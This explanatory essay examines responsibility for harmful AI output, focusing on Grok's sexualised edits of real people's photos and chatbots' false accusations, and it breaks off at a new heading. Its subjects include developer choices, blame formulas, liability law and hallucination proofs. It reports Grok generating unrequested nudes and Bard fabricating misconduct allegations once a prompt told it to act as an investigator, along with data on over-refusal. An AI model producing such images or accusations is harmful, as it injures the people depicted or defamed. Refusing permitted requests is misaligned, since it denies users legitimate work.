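# Responsibility for harmful AI-generated content: developer choices and model properties

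## How a generative system comes to produce harmful content

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio and video in response to users' requests. Some of this content is harmful, such as sexual images of real people who never consented to them, scenes of violence, and false accusations against named people. When such a case becomes public, people usually argue about where the fault lies. The company may blame the user who made the request or a lapse in its safeguards. Critics blame the way the company designed the product. Others say that models of this kind produce such content no matter who builds them.

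Most of these answers came in response to Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. In the winter of 2025–26, users had it turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexualised images in great numbers. Fortune (2026) reported that X repeated a comment by Elon Musk, who controls both companies, that anyone making illegal content with Grok would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploads it. The German broadcaster DW quoted a post from Grok's own account about "lapses in safeguards", but the chatbot writes that account's replies, so the post is weak evidence of the company's view. xAI and X also told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that "users bear primary responsibility" for what they generate. The Commissioner's report, *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), rejected this because the two companies had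 built the tool, hosted it and offered it as a business. Salvaggio (2026), *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster*, presents the critics' case at length and traces Grok's output to particular decisions by xAI's executives and engineers.

The activist Robby Starbuck sued Google, alleging that its chatbots had made up crimes about him, including an assault conviction. According to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*, a Google spokesperson called hallucinations "a well-known issue for all LLMs". Hallucinations are false statements that a model presents as fact, and LLMs are large language models, the kind used in chatbots. The spokesperson added that a creative enough user can get a chatbot to say something misleading, which places part of the blame on the user.

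xAI itself has changed names twice. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, became its parent in February 2026, and xAI later took the name SpaceXAI. In October Musk agreed to a second change, to SpaceXSI, after President Trump had urged people to speak of "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence, as Reuters reported in *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026). The full name is now SpaceX Super Intelligence. Most of what people have written about Grok's images says xAI.

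### From training data to finished product

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that training has adjusted. Users interact with a product that adds instructions, filters and buttons to the model. People often call the whole product "the model", which causes much confusion.

| Stage | Who decides | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection and filtering | The company that trains the model | What the model has any chance to learn |
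| Pretraining | The same company | The model's basic abilities and habits |
| Post-training | The same company, or another that trains a copy further | How the model responds, and what it refuses |
| System prompt | The company that runs the product | Tone, limits, how the model reads doubtful requests |
| Prompt rewriting | The company that runs the product, though software picks the words | What the generator actually receives |
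| Input and output filters | The company that runs the product | Which requests get in and which results get out |
| Product features | The company that runs the product | Whose pictures go in, who sees what comes out |
| Release | The company that owns the model | Who can use it, and with which of the other layers |

The company that trains a model is often the one that runs it, but not always. When Grok began generating images in August 2024, it used another company's model, so xAI had not chosen the training data.

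Training data comes mostly from the web, and developers can filter it by removing certain material before training starts. Runway, which makes video generators, writes in *Our Approach to Child Safety* that it screens its data to avoid training on sexual content involving minors or adults. Salvaggio notes that OpenAI removed pornography from the data for its image generator DALL-E and rewrote poor picture descriptions from the web. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, comes next. A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text, and an image model learns to produce a picture that fits a description. The company chooses the data, the model's size and the training method, but it does not decide one by one which bodies the model will be able to draw or which biographies it will be able to write.

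Post-training is the later training that shapes how a model responds. Much of it is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For instance, OpenAI fine-tuned its models on questions and answers so that ChatGPT would reply to a question, where a freshly pretrained model might just continue the text. Companies also train models to refuse certain requests at this stage.

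The system prompt is a set of standing instructions from the developer that the model receives with every request. The developer can change it quickly, without training the model again. Salvaggio points to a line in Grok's public system prompt telling the model that "teenage" or "girl" in an image request "does not necessarily imply underage". He thinks the line may have made the model less cautious about images of children, which is plausible, but he did not test it.

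Prompt rewriting automatically expands or alters a user's request before the model generates anything. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, describes a mode that reasons about "a basic prompt" and searches the web before making the picture. Salvaggio concludes that under such a design the user's words are not directly responsible for the result, but this goes too far as a general rule. Someone who explicitly requests a naked picture of a neighbour has still asked for that picture, however the software rephrases the request. Rewriting matters more to responsibility when the request is vague.

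Input and output filters are programs, separate from the generative model, that block requests before generation or results after it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a fairly full example. A language model checks the request against policy before it reaches the image generator. A second program examines the text together with any uploaded picture, and also inspects the finished image before the user sees it.

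Stricter safeguards can reduce unsafe output, but they can also block more permitted requests. OpenAI (2025) measured this trade-off for an earlier image generator by automatically rerunning thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to get past the safeguards. With filters alone, 4.5% of outcomes were unsafe and the system wrongly refused 5.9% of permitted requests. When the chat model could refuse as well, the unsafe share fell to 2.9% and the wrongful refusals rose to 14.4%. Somebody has to choose the balance between the two. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, written by OpenAI's lead for model behaviour about the launch of the same generator, describes a move away from blanket refusals in sensitive areas and towards a narrower aim of preventing real-world harm. Even a very good filter will let some harmful content through when usage is this high.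 People now make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), so one failure in a million would come to 4,000 a week.

Features are easy to overlook because they don't change the model. In March 2025 xAI connected image generation to the @Grok account, which answers people inside threads on X, and about a month later it added editing. Pictures made in Grok's separate app stay private until the user shares a link, while pictures @Grok makes in a public thread are public by default. xAI made no separate privacy assessment for the account, arguing that it was only another way to reach existing functions. The Privacy Commissioner disagreed because everyone with access to the thread can see the result. The Commissioner seems right, since that exposure is most of the difference between the app and the account for the person in the photograph.

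When releasing a system, the developer decides who may use it, in what form and after what tests. A company that keeps the model on its own servers can add a filter at any time. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download its trained parameters, modify them, and run the model without the developer's system prompt or filters.

### Two requests, followed through

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a colleague in a winter coat and innocently asks for a version that looks like a summer holiday. The model has to replace the coat, but the user has not said with what. If holiday pictures in the training data often show swimwear, the model will tend to produce swimwear too. Filtering pornography out of the data makes a nude less likely but does little to prevent a bikini. Post-training can teach the model to keep a real person's clothing modest. It can also make the face more faithful to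 the photograph, as xAI did with the image model it released in July 2025. That improves harmless edits but also makes harmful ones worse.

The system prompt might forbid the model to undress anyone, or might encourage it to interpret requests generously. The rewriting step then expands "summer holiday" into several lines about light, place and dress, and can add a skimpy outfit that neither the user nor any employee specified. The user's request contains nothing for an input filter to block, but an output filter can inspect the finished picture and stop it if it shows too much. If the output filter fails, the product's features determine whether one person sees the image or a whole thread does.

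Suppose a user asks a chatbot what a certain town councillor is known for. The training data contains three short items about the councillor from a local paper. Some may be removed before training, since developers such as OpenAI filter out personal information. This is a sensible privacy measure, but it presumably leaves the model with even less information about people like the councillor. Pretraining also covers the careers of thousands of other councillors, from which the model can put together a plausible one, including a scandal. Post-training can reward either a confident answer or an "I don't know." If the product has a search feature, the system prompt can tell the model to search the web first, but a careless rewording of the question into a search query can return results about someone else with the same name.

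Suppose the answer then states that the councillor resigned over missing funds. The filters that would have caught the holiday picture let this statement through because it contains no sexual words or violence and reads like any other sentence about local politics.

### Developer choices and model properties

A *developer choice* is a decision by the company that builds or runs the system about data, training, instructions, filters, features or release. A *model property* is a tendency or ability of the trained model itself, before anyone adds instructions and filters. The two overlap. The councillor's invented scandal comes from a tendency of the model, which results partly from how a company trained it.

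Attributing harmful content to a property of the model does not settle whether the developer is responsible. An *unavoidable property* is one that any model of the kind would have, whatever its developer did. A *default property* follows from ordinary training, but the developer could have reduced it by a known measure. People call both "inherent", which hides this difference. If a property is unavoidable, the training is not to blame, though a company still chose to release the model and could have put filters around it. A default property excuses nobody, because leaving a default alone is also a developer choice.

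Google's remark about hallucinations shows how easily an unavoidable property can be confused with a default that developers could have changed. Even if every language model on the market invents facts, the problem may not be unavoidable, because every company may have trained its models in the same way and skipped the same remedy. Telling the two apart requires comparing models trained differently, or one model before and after a change. A tendency can also be partly unavoidable and partly a default, if some developers have reduced it but nobody knows how to eliminate it. The classification also depends on the date. A company cannot have neglected a measure that nobody had yet found, so the same tendency may count as a default in a 2026 model but not in a 2022 one.

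Published safety tests usually measure the whole system, which makes them a poor guide to the properties of the model itself. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI wrote prompts meant to produce forbidden images and ran them through the full product. When it tested the larger of two models with sexual prompts, 10.4% produced a harmless image, the safeguards blocked 89.1%, and 0.52% produced a forbidden image that a user would have seen. For violence and gore, the figures were 83.1%, 16.3% and 0.64%. The rates of forbidden images were similar, but the safeguards blocked a much larger share of the sexual prompts. Because the blocked prompts include some that the system stopped before generating an image, readers can't infer from these figures what the model would have produced without safeguards.

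### What the user asked for

Nearly every image generator makes images only when users ask, but a user can ask for an image without asking for what is wrong with it. In January 2026, Musk wrote that Grok "does not spontaneously generate images" but makes them only on request, and that if "adversarial hacking" of prompts leads to something unexpected, the company fixes the bug. Tom's Guide printed his reply in *I'm not aware of it*. However, *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* reports that Grok's "spicy" mode had in the past produced nudes that nobody requested.

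Harmful output is *requested* when the user asked for the harmful element itself, and *unrequested* when that element came from somewhere else in the system. A user who requests it clearly bears some responsibility, and the remaining question is whether the company should have built a system that complies. The relevant model property here is the ability to produce such content. When the output is unrequested, the user bears little or no responsibility, and the relevant property is the model's tendency to produce it. Some cases fall in between, such as the summer holiday, or a "spicy" setting that invites something sexual without saying what.

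Users request most sexual and violent output, and a program or a person can recognise it from the image or text alone. Grok already labelled some of its images as not safe for work and made users click to view them, so Salvaggio reasonably concludes that the same detector could have kept them off the public feed. He grants that detectors make mistakes. They also cannot tell from an image whether the person shown consented, which is what defines non-consensual intimate imagery: sexual images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. xAI and X told the Privacy Commissioner that they had no process for checking consent, and the Commissioner accepted that such a check might be impractical on a service open to everyone. A developer can still refuse to generate any sexual images of real people, although this would also exclude the few to which the person would have agreed.

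When a model produces defamatory output, meaning false statements that damage someone's reputation, the user usually wanted a true answer. The false answer looks just like a true one, so a filter would need facts about the person to detect it. For a local councillor with little press coverage, there may be no record to check against.

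## What it means to divide responsibility

Two people can agree on exactly how a chatbot came to accuse the town councillor of taking money and still disagree about who is responsible, because they may be applying different tests. Four tests come up most often:

- *Causal contribution*: would the harm have happened without this decision or property?
- *Control*: could this party have steered the result?
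- *Foreseeability*: did this party know that such harm was likely, or should it have known?
- *Feasible alternative*: could this party have done something else, at a bearable cost, that would have prevented or reduced the harm? Lawyers often use this test to show that a product has a design defect.

The company that released the chatbot clearly contributed to the harm, since without the release nobody would have read the accusation. It had less control over what the accusation said, because no employee wrote it or could have found it in the model beforehand, though somebody did decide whether the chatbot would search the web first. Whether the harm was foreseeable depends on how specifically it is described. The company had good reason to expect that the chatbot would falsely accuse somebody, but it could not have predicted that this councillor would be accused. It could have made the chatbot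 decline questions about little-known people, but the chatbot would then have withheld many true answers too, so people will disagree about whether that alternative was reasonable.

The user who asked about the councillor also contributed, because there would have been no accusation without the question. But the user could not control the answer and had no particular reason to expect a false one. Hardly anyone would blame the user, so causal contribution alone is a poor guide to responsibility.

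### Scoring the causes

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn the yes-or-no test for causation into a number. A factor is decisive if changing it alone would have prevented the outcome. Its degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other factors that would have to change before it became decisive. A factor that is not a cause has a degree of 0. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five voters must switch before any remaining vote is decisive, so each of the eleven voters has a degree of 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six voters in the majority has a degree of 1.

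The method requires writing the situation down as variables and equations. For an image generator, suppose that a harmful picture reaches the user only if the model is capable of making it, the input filter fails and the output filter fails. Suppose also that the capability can come from either of two sources: explicit images in the training data, or the model's recombining harmless images, such as swimwear photographs and anatomical drawings. With 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the equations are:

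harm = min(capability, input filter fails, output filter fails)

capability = max(explicit images, recombination)

In the case at hand, everything equals 1.

| Factor | Other changes needed first | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter failed | 0 | 1 |
| Output filter failed | 0 | 1 |
| Explicit images in the training data | 1 (no recombination) | 1/2 |
| Recombination of harmless images | 1 (no explicit images) | 1/2 |

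The scores add up to 3, so they are not shares of a fixed whole. Adding the user's request as another necessary condition gives it a score of 1 too and does not lower the other scores.

The score for the explicit images is right as a statement about causes, because deleting them would not have prevented the harm in this example. It may seem too low for a company that trained on them, but the company built the whole capability, which scores 1. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, accepts that such results depend on how one models the situation and that there may be no single right model. He considers this an advantage because it shifts the argument to which model describes the world better. Here people would argue about whether recombination is enough by itself, which researchers can test by training models on different data. If it is not enough, the explicit images score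 1.

The simple formula also ignores the size of each contribution. Chockler and Halpern imagine one person dumping 900 pounds of garbage on a porch and another dumping 100, when the porch can hold only 999. Both people score 1/2, which seems wrong. Chockler and Halpern suggest weighting the factors, which would change the scores to 0.9 and 0.1. Weights could also work for sources of training data, if someone can measure how much each source contributes.

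Responsibility in this sense assumes that all the facts are known. Chockler and Halpern define blame as the expected degree of responsibility given what the agent believed before acting. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and none of them knows which rifle has the only live bullet, the marksman with the bullet has a responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a blame of 1/10.

Suppose a developer decides to launch with the existing output filter instead of improving it. To keep the calculation simple, assume the developer is certain that the model is capable, that someone will make the request and that the input filter will miss it. The decision then scores 1 if the output filter is inadequate, because harm follows, and 0 if it is adequate. If the developer puts the probability of an inadequate filter at 0.1, the blame is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. If an internal test raises that estimate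 to 0.9 and the developer launches anyway, the blame is 0.9, even though the filter and the harmful picture are the same in both cases.

A developer's blame is fairly judged by what it would have known after reasonable testing, though no formula can settle how much testing is reasonable. If only its actual beliefs counted, a developer could apparently keep its blame low by never testing anything. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case, in which a doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The blame is 0 if judged by what the doctor believed. A lawyer might reply that the danger was well documented and that the doctor should have checked the patient's blood pressure, and the blame is high if judged by what the doctor would then have known.

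Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out a person's intentions and the other actions the person could have taken, though they think moral judgement needs both. Their numbers therefore help assess causal contribution and foreseeability, but not whether a feasible alternative existed.

### Splitting the effect of several measures

A sole voter who elects a candidate 1–0 and a voter in a 100–99 majority both score 1 for responsibility, although the second shared the decision with 99 others. Chockler and Halpern mention the Shapley value, an idea from game theory, as a way to tell such cases apart. It divides a total among contributors by averaging what each one adds over every order in which they could join. Unlike the responsibility scores, these shares add up to the total.

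The Shapley value can divide the effect of several safety measures. The following numbers are invented.

| Measures in place | Harmful outputs per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| None | 400 |
| Data filtering only | 300 |
| Output filter only | 40 |
| Both | 20 |

Data filtering removes 100 harmful outputs if it comes first, but only 20 if it comes after the output filter, which has already caught the other 80. The average is 60. The output filter removes 360 if it comes first and 280 if it comes second, for an average of 320. If each measure is credited with its average, the two together account for 380 of the original 400 harmful outputs.

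A critic who says that unfiltered data accounts for 100 harmful outputs and a company that says it accounts for 20 could both be quoting these figures correctly. The average, 60, is a sensible compromise, but it is a convention. It also divides the effect between measures rather than people. If one company could have taken both measures and took neither, it is responsible for all 380 harmful outputs. If one company trained the model and another ran the product, assigning 60 to the first and 320 to the second might be a starting point, though the second company also chose which model to use.

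The remaining 20 are "inherent" only in the sense that the two measures tried did not prevent them. If the developer then trains the model to refuse such requests and the number falls to 5, at least 15 of the 20 were avoidable, and another measure might remove some of the last 5.

### Whether every property is a choice

Some people see little point in separating model properties from developer choices, because the developer chose to train and release the model. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, makes the best recent case for a version of this view. He points out that every machine learning system starts with a goal that a person set. Even next-word prediction, which needs no human-labeled data, is a goal that somebody chose. People make further choices at every later stage, so human intentions shape the whole system. One of his examples is an American health-care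 algorithm that put sick Black patients at a disadvantage in getting extra care. Nobody wanted this result, but it followed from the designers' choice to use past medical costs as a stand-in for medical need.

Pointing out that developers chose to train and release their models is a good answer to anyone who talks as if harmful output had no cause, but it applies equally to every developer. A company whose product makes 400 harmful outputs per 1,000 requests and a company whose product makes 20 both made that choice. Distinguishing between them requires asking what each knew and what each could have done. Hilbert avoids the crude version of this position by grading responsibility according to how specific and foreseeable each party's intention was. He also admits that existing law has no settled way to divide responsibility when many parties build one system.

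Hilbert compares setting the goal to parents' choice of language and values, and he compares training to upbringing and schooling. The comparison partly weakens his argument, since people seldom hold parents answerable for everything a grown child says. But a chatbot, unlike a grown child, cannot answer for what it says, so responsibility has to fall on the people and companies involved.

### Harm that nobody could predict

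Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is justly responsible. He starts from the idea that people are responsible only if they know the relevant facts and can choose freely among alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine specifies how it behaves, and an operator who uses it as specified takes over control and responsibility. If the machine departs from its specification, the manufacturer is responsible.

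A neural network, the kind of program behind generative models, does not fit this arrangement because nobody writes its behaviour line by line. It contains no readable list of what it has learned, so its makers have to give it examples and watch what comes out. One of Matthias's cases is a learning lift that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and the building's owner did nothing wrong. Matthias thinks society will not give up such machines and must therefore face the gap in responsibility.

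The best reply draws on two of his own footnotes. In one he allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without properly warning of the dangers. In the other he grants that people can predict a machine's errors statistically, but dismisses this because a statistic guarantees nothing about the particular case. For a product with millions of users, the statistic is what matters. A developer can estimate how many photographs will go wrong without foreseeing which ones, as OpenAI does when it publishes failure rates for its image generators. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law and autonomous AI agents, similarly argues that developers should not escape liability just because the particular chain of events was novel or obscure.

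Matthias's argument is also stronger for machines that keep learning while in use, as his lift does. Companies usually train a chatbot or image generator before releasing it, so they can test the same model that users will get. A gap may remain for a new kind of harm that no reasonable test would have revealed, but only until the first cases become known. After the winter of 2025–26, no company can plausibly claim it could not foresee users asking an image editor to undress people.

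Even when a harm is predictable, it can be hard to hold any one person responsible if many people contributed to it. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands and described how it arises among government officials. In an AI company, different people may gather the data, train the model, write the system prompt and approve the launch. In Chockler and Halpern's voting example, each voter's responsibility for a unanimous decision falls as the committee grows. If a committee of eleven unanimously approves a launch by majority rule, each member has a responsibility of 1/6, and on a unanimous committee of 1,001 it would be 1/501.

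Thompson thinks the usual answers, blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation collectively, distort the idea of responsibility. He prefers to ask whether each official contributed to the result and did so voluntarily, and to examine the excuses related to each question. One engineer might say that the launch would have gone ahead anyway, an excuse about causes. Another might say that nobody had told them the filter was failing, an excuse about knowledge. These questions matter when deciding whom to praise, dismiss or prosecute, but they matter less to the person depicted in the image, who can hold the company as a whole to account for what it could have done. The many hands become a serious obstacle for that person when they belong to several companies that blame each other.

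### The user who asks

X holds that people who prompt Grok for illegal images should bear the consequences, and this position is stronger than some critics allow. Someone who deliberately requests a naked picture of a neighbour meets all four tests. That person initiated the harm, decided what to request, knew what Grok would produce and could have refrained.

There is also an old legal idea that a deliberate act can displace an earlier cause. Chockler and Halpern discuss an example from the legal scholars Hart and Honoré, in which A throws a lighted cigarette into bracken near a forest. Just as the fire is about to go out, B deliberately pours oil on it, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré hold that only B caused the forest fire. Chockler and Halpern think the answer depends on what B would have done without A's fire. If B would have started a fire anyway, A is not a cause. If B acted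 only after seeing A's fire, A is also a cause, with a responsibility of 1/2. A user who would have made the image with whatever software was available resembles the B who would have started a fire anyway. But if a user tried it only because the social network they were already using had a built-in editing tool, the company's choice of features helped bring about the request.

The user's share also depends on the wording of the request. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) compares four requests about a named man. A user who asks what the system knows about him, or what crimes he has committed, wants facts, so an invented robbery is the system's false statement. A user who asks for a story in which he commits a robbery has asked for fiction, and is at fault if they pass it on as fact. A request for factual support for the claim that he committed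 a robbery falls between these cases. Henderson and colleagues would also put more of the liability on a user who goes to great lengths to get around the safeguards and uses the system to bully people, though they note that one could still argue the company should have taken more precautions.

The best reply to X is that the user's guilt does not reduce the company's. When both the request and the failed filter were necessary, both score 1. Chockler and Halpern cite a similar principle in American injury law, that one wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink because another also caused the injury. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full sum from whichever wrongdoer can pay. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) proposes this rule for negligent users and operators of generative AI, because the user usually has less money.

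The company also sees the total number of images, which no single user sees. Salvaggio cites an estimate of about 6,700 undressed images an hour on X. Each user is responsible for a few of them, but only the company could change the rate for everyone. Salvaggio reads X's statement as treating Grok like a neutral tool, and objects that Photoshop does not automatically publish what people make with it.

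Blaming the user becomes uncomfortable when the user is the person harmed. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of the chatbot service Character.AI after her 14-year-old son's suicide, alleging that the company was responsible for what its chatbot had said. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) reports that the company's motion to dismiss implied that the user was responsible.

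### How technical design affects liability

Henderson and colleagues examined how American law would treat a chatbot's false accusations, help with crimes and encouragement of self-harm, and concluded that liability depends heavily on technical design. One reason is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. A system that only quotes web pages resembles a search engine, and courts have protected the snippets in search results. A system that composes new sentences will probably get no protection for them. A system that looks up pages and paraphrases them falls in between, because it can add a falsehood that appears in none of its sources.

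The design with the least legal risk may not be the safest for users. Henderson and colleagues mention a system that could only quote sources and answered a question about what to do during a seizure with the "Do Not Do This" section of a medical website. Hiring people to write better example answers can make a model safer, but it also makes the model's output look more like the company's own speech and may show that the company knew about a danger. A company that avoids looking for problems may therefore be in a stronger legal position than one that tries to fix them.

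Defamation law adds a further difficulty because liability can depend on the speaker's state of mind. A public figure in the United States must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. A chatbot has no state of mind, and the company may know only that its chatbot makes things up, not that a particular statement is false. A user who believes the statement and repeats it may also have a defence. Henderson and colleagues were troubled that nobody might be liable.

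They did not want to make companies pay for every false statement either. Developers might respond by training models to say only nice things about people, which is easier than making them accurate, and such a model could withhold true information about a sexual predator. No known safeguard could prevent every error. When they tested Google's chatbot Bard, it declined to answer a plain question about what Henderson was accused of. When they added a short instruction to act as an investigator before the same question, it produced detailed, false allegations of academic misconduct.

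One proposal is to drop the state-of-mind requirement for AI defamation and judge the system's design instead. A company would be liable only if it had not used standard practices for reducing the risk, and following agreed best practices would protect it from lawsuits. This is close to the feasible-alternative test, and it rewards companies for looking for problems. Its weakness is that it relies on standard practice, when a whole industry may have neglected the same remedy.

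Later writers have mostly agreed that searching for a machine's intentions is not useful. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, warn that rules based on intention could leave the use of AI programs free from liability, and recommend familiar objective standards instead. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, by contrast, would let courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, without treating the system as a person.

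In *Inevitable Errors*, Lidsky and Daves (2025) are more lenient toward the companies. They would require developers to warn users about hallucinations and to keep search records for a limited time, so that people can prove damage to their reputations. A developer that did both would count as a distributor of information, like a bookseller, and users who carelessly spread a falsehood would be held responsible as careless journalists are. The records would help someone in the councillor's position. The warnings would probably help less, since they go to the user and not to the person accused. Henderson and colleagues had already noted that many users ignore such warnings and that, despite them, lawyers had relied on court cases ChatGPT invented.

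Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, doubts that AI needs new legislation. He argues that courts can apply general principles of law case by case, and that premature rules can lock in early designs and favour established companies. That worry is reasonable for any official list of best practices, because measures for reducing false statements change quickly. Judges have begun to narrow Section 230 without a new statute. In 2023, Henderson and colleagues cited a Pennsylvania ruling that protected TikTok in a lawsuit over a deadly "Blackout Challenge". According to Hilbert, a federal appeals court has since held that what TikTok's algorithm selects for users is the company's own expression, which Section 230 does not protect.

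## Why language models make false statements about people

Google responded to Starbuck's lawsuit by saying that hallucinations are a well-known issue for all LLMs, a claim with mathematical support. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that a certain kind of language model must invent facts at a certain rate, even if its training text contains no errors. The case that a harmful output comes from an unavoidable property is strongest for these inventions. The proof doesn't cover falsehoods that somebody else wrote, which a chatbot can also repeat.

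### Copied or invented

A chatbot that falsely says a town councillor took money may be repeating a false newspaper report, in which case the developer could have prevented the statement by leaving the article out of the training data. If nobody ever wrote that the councillor took money, the model generated the accusation itself, and cleaning the data would not have prevented it.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that matches a model's output to its training text. As the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it, the tool first splits the output into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Starting from each word, it looks for the longest run of tokens that also occurs verbatim in the training text. It then adjusts runs that end mid-word and discards any that lie inside a longer match. In a model's short biography of the singer Celine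 Dion, the matches included "Born on March 30, 1968, in" and "Her career took off when she won the 1988".

A match for the words "resigned over missing funds" does not by itself show that anyone wrote them about this councillor, because they probably occur in reports about dozens of politicians. To show that the model copied the accusation, someone would have to find a document that contains both the councillor's name and the accusation.

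Failing to find a match is weaker evidence, because OLMoTrace recognises only exact wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that, on computer code with some names changed, OLMoTrace did well on passages of 7 tokens but poorly on those longer than 15, because every changed name broke the match. A reworded newspaper story would presumably be hard to match for the same reason. In *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), researchers traced a model's answers to moral questions and found that 86% of the matched tokens were in its intermediate reasoning and only about 1% in its decisions. A model's conclusion may therefore depend heavily on its training text without sharing any wording with it.

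The tool also requires access to the training text, which the companies behind the most popular chatbots do not publish. To use it on one of those chatbots, the councillor would need a court order or the company's help. If the chatbot searched the web before answering, the falsehood may have come from a page it found, and only a record of the search would show that.

### Generating an answer and judging one

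Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the proof to models that receive questions and may reply "I don't know". They compare generating a valid answer with the apparently easier task of judging whether a given answer is valid. In the judging task, half of the answers are valid and the other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can act as the judge, because it assigns a probability to every possible answer. It accepts an answer if the probability is above a cutoff, which is 1 divided by the number of possible wrong answers, and rejects it otherwise. The proof shows that a model that judges badly must also generate badly:

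error rate ≥ 2 × judging error rate − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − miscalibration

For example, a model that answers questions about people's birthdays might have learned the date for 80% of the questions, while the other 20% concern people whose birthdays never appeared in its training text. For these unseen people, it can only give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates per person, so the cutoff is 1/364. Since 1/365 is below the cutoff, the judge rejects every date for an unseen person, including the right one. These wrongly rejected true statements make up 20% of the true half of the test, or 10% of the whole, so the judging error rate is 0.10. Each question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". If miscalibration is zero, the bound is 2 × 0.10 − 2/364, or about 19.5%. The model's actual error rate is 19.9%, since it guesses for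 one person in five and is almost always wrong.

Miscalibration here is the difference between how often the model produces answers above the cutoff and how often such answers occur in real text. Pretraining tends to make it small, because if it were large, raising or lowering the probabilities of those answers would improve the model's predictions, and training would make that adjustment.

### Facts that appear only once

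Nobody can directly count the people missing from a training set, but a method that goes back to Alan Turing can estimate their share. If someone reads a large pile of birthday notices in random order, and one notice in five concerns a person who appears nowhere else in the pile, then roughly one in five of the next notices will concern someone new. The share of facts that appear exactly once therefore estimates how much is missing. In theory, a model could memorise the people who appear once, so the false statements it cannot avoid making up are about the people who are missing.

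For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ once-only share − (2 ÷ wrong answers) − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − miscalibration

N is the number of training examples. Suppose a model has trained on 100 million short biographical statements that each give a birthday, and 20% of them concern people who appear only once. Then the bound is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, so a perfectly calibrated model would get at least 18% of birthdays wrong. With a million statements the bound falls to about 8%, and with 10,000 it guarantees nothing, because the third term alone is 0.90. The bound falls because the proof is less informative for small collections, not because models trained on them are more accurate.

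The bound is also uninformative about facts that appear many times, such as Einstein's birthday. Kalai and Vempala note that it does not explain invented references to books and articles, since published works usually appear in many places.

The mathematical argument explains invented birthdays better than invented crimes. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers, and no pattern helps a model find the right one. Whether someone has a conviction for assault is a yes-or-no question, and "no" is right for most people, so a model could do well on it without knowing anything about the person. An open question, such as what a particular councillor is known for, has thousands of possible wrong answers. Even then, the argument implies only that some of the details will be false, and a false detail could as easily be a term on the parks committee as a crime.

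### What the bound assumes

The result concerns a freshly pretrained model, which imitates its training text. Biographies normally give a date of birth and rarely mention that the writer doesn't know it, so the model will give a date for anyone. If the model from the birthday example instead replied "I don't know" about every unseen person, it would make no errors. Its miscalibration would rise to 0.20, because it would give dates less often than the training text does, and the bound would fall below zero.

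A model can therefore avoid the bound by abstaining, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. They write that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. Their counterexample is a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program would have limited use as a chatbot, but it would never defame the councillor. Products also resemble base models less than the bound requires. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before post-training and less so afterwards.

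The proof also assumes that the training text is free of errors and that users ask about people in the same proportions as the text mentions them. Both are unrealistic, and Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these assumptions don't hold. Less obviously, Kalai and Vempala's framework treats any statement in the source of the training text as a fact, as *Innovation* (2026) points out. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore be hallucinating if it made a true statement that Wikipedia lacks, but not if it repeated one of Wikipedia's mistakes, even if that mistake damaged someone's reputation.

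Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* that hallucination results from the structure of the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, because this design compels a model to continue a text fluently. This may help explain why every general chatbot makes some things up, but it cannot explain why one transformer makes up ten times as much as another.

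### Recognising a name

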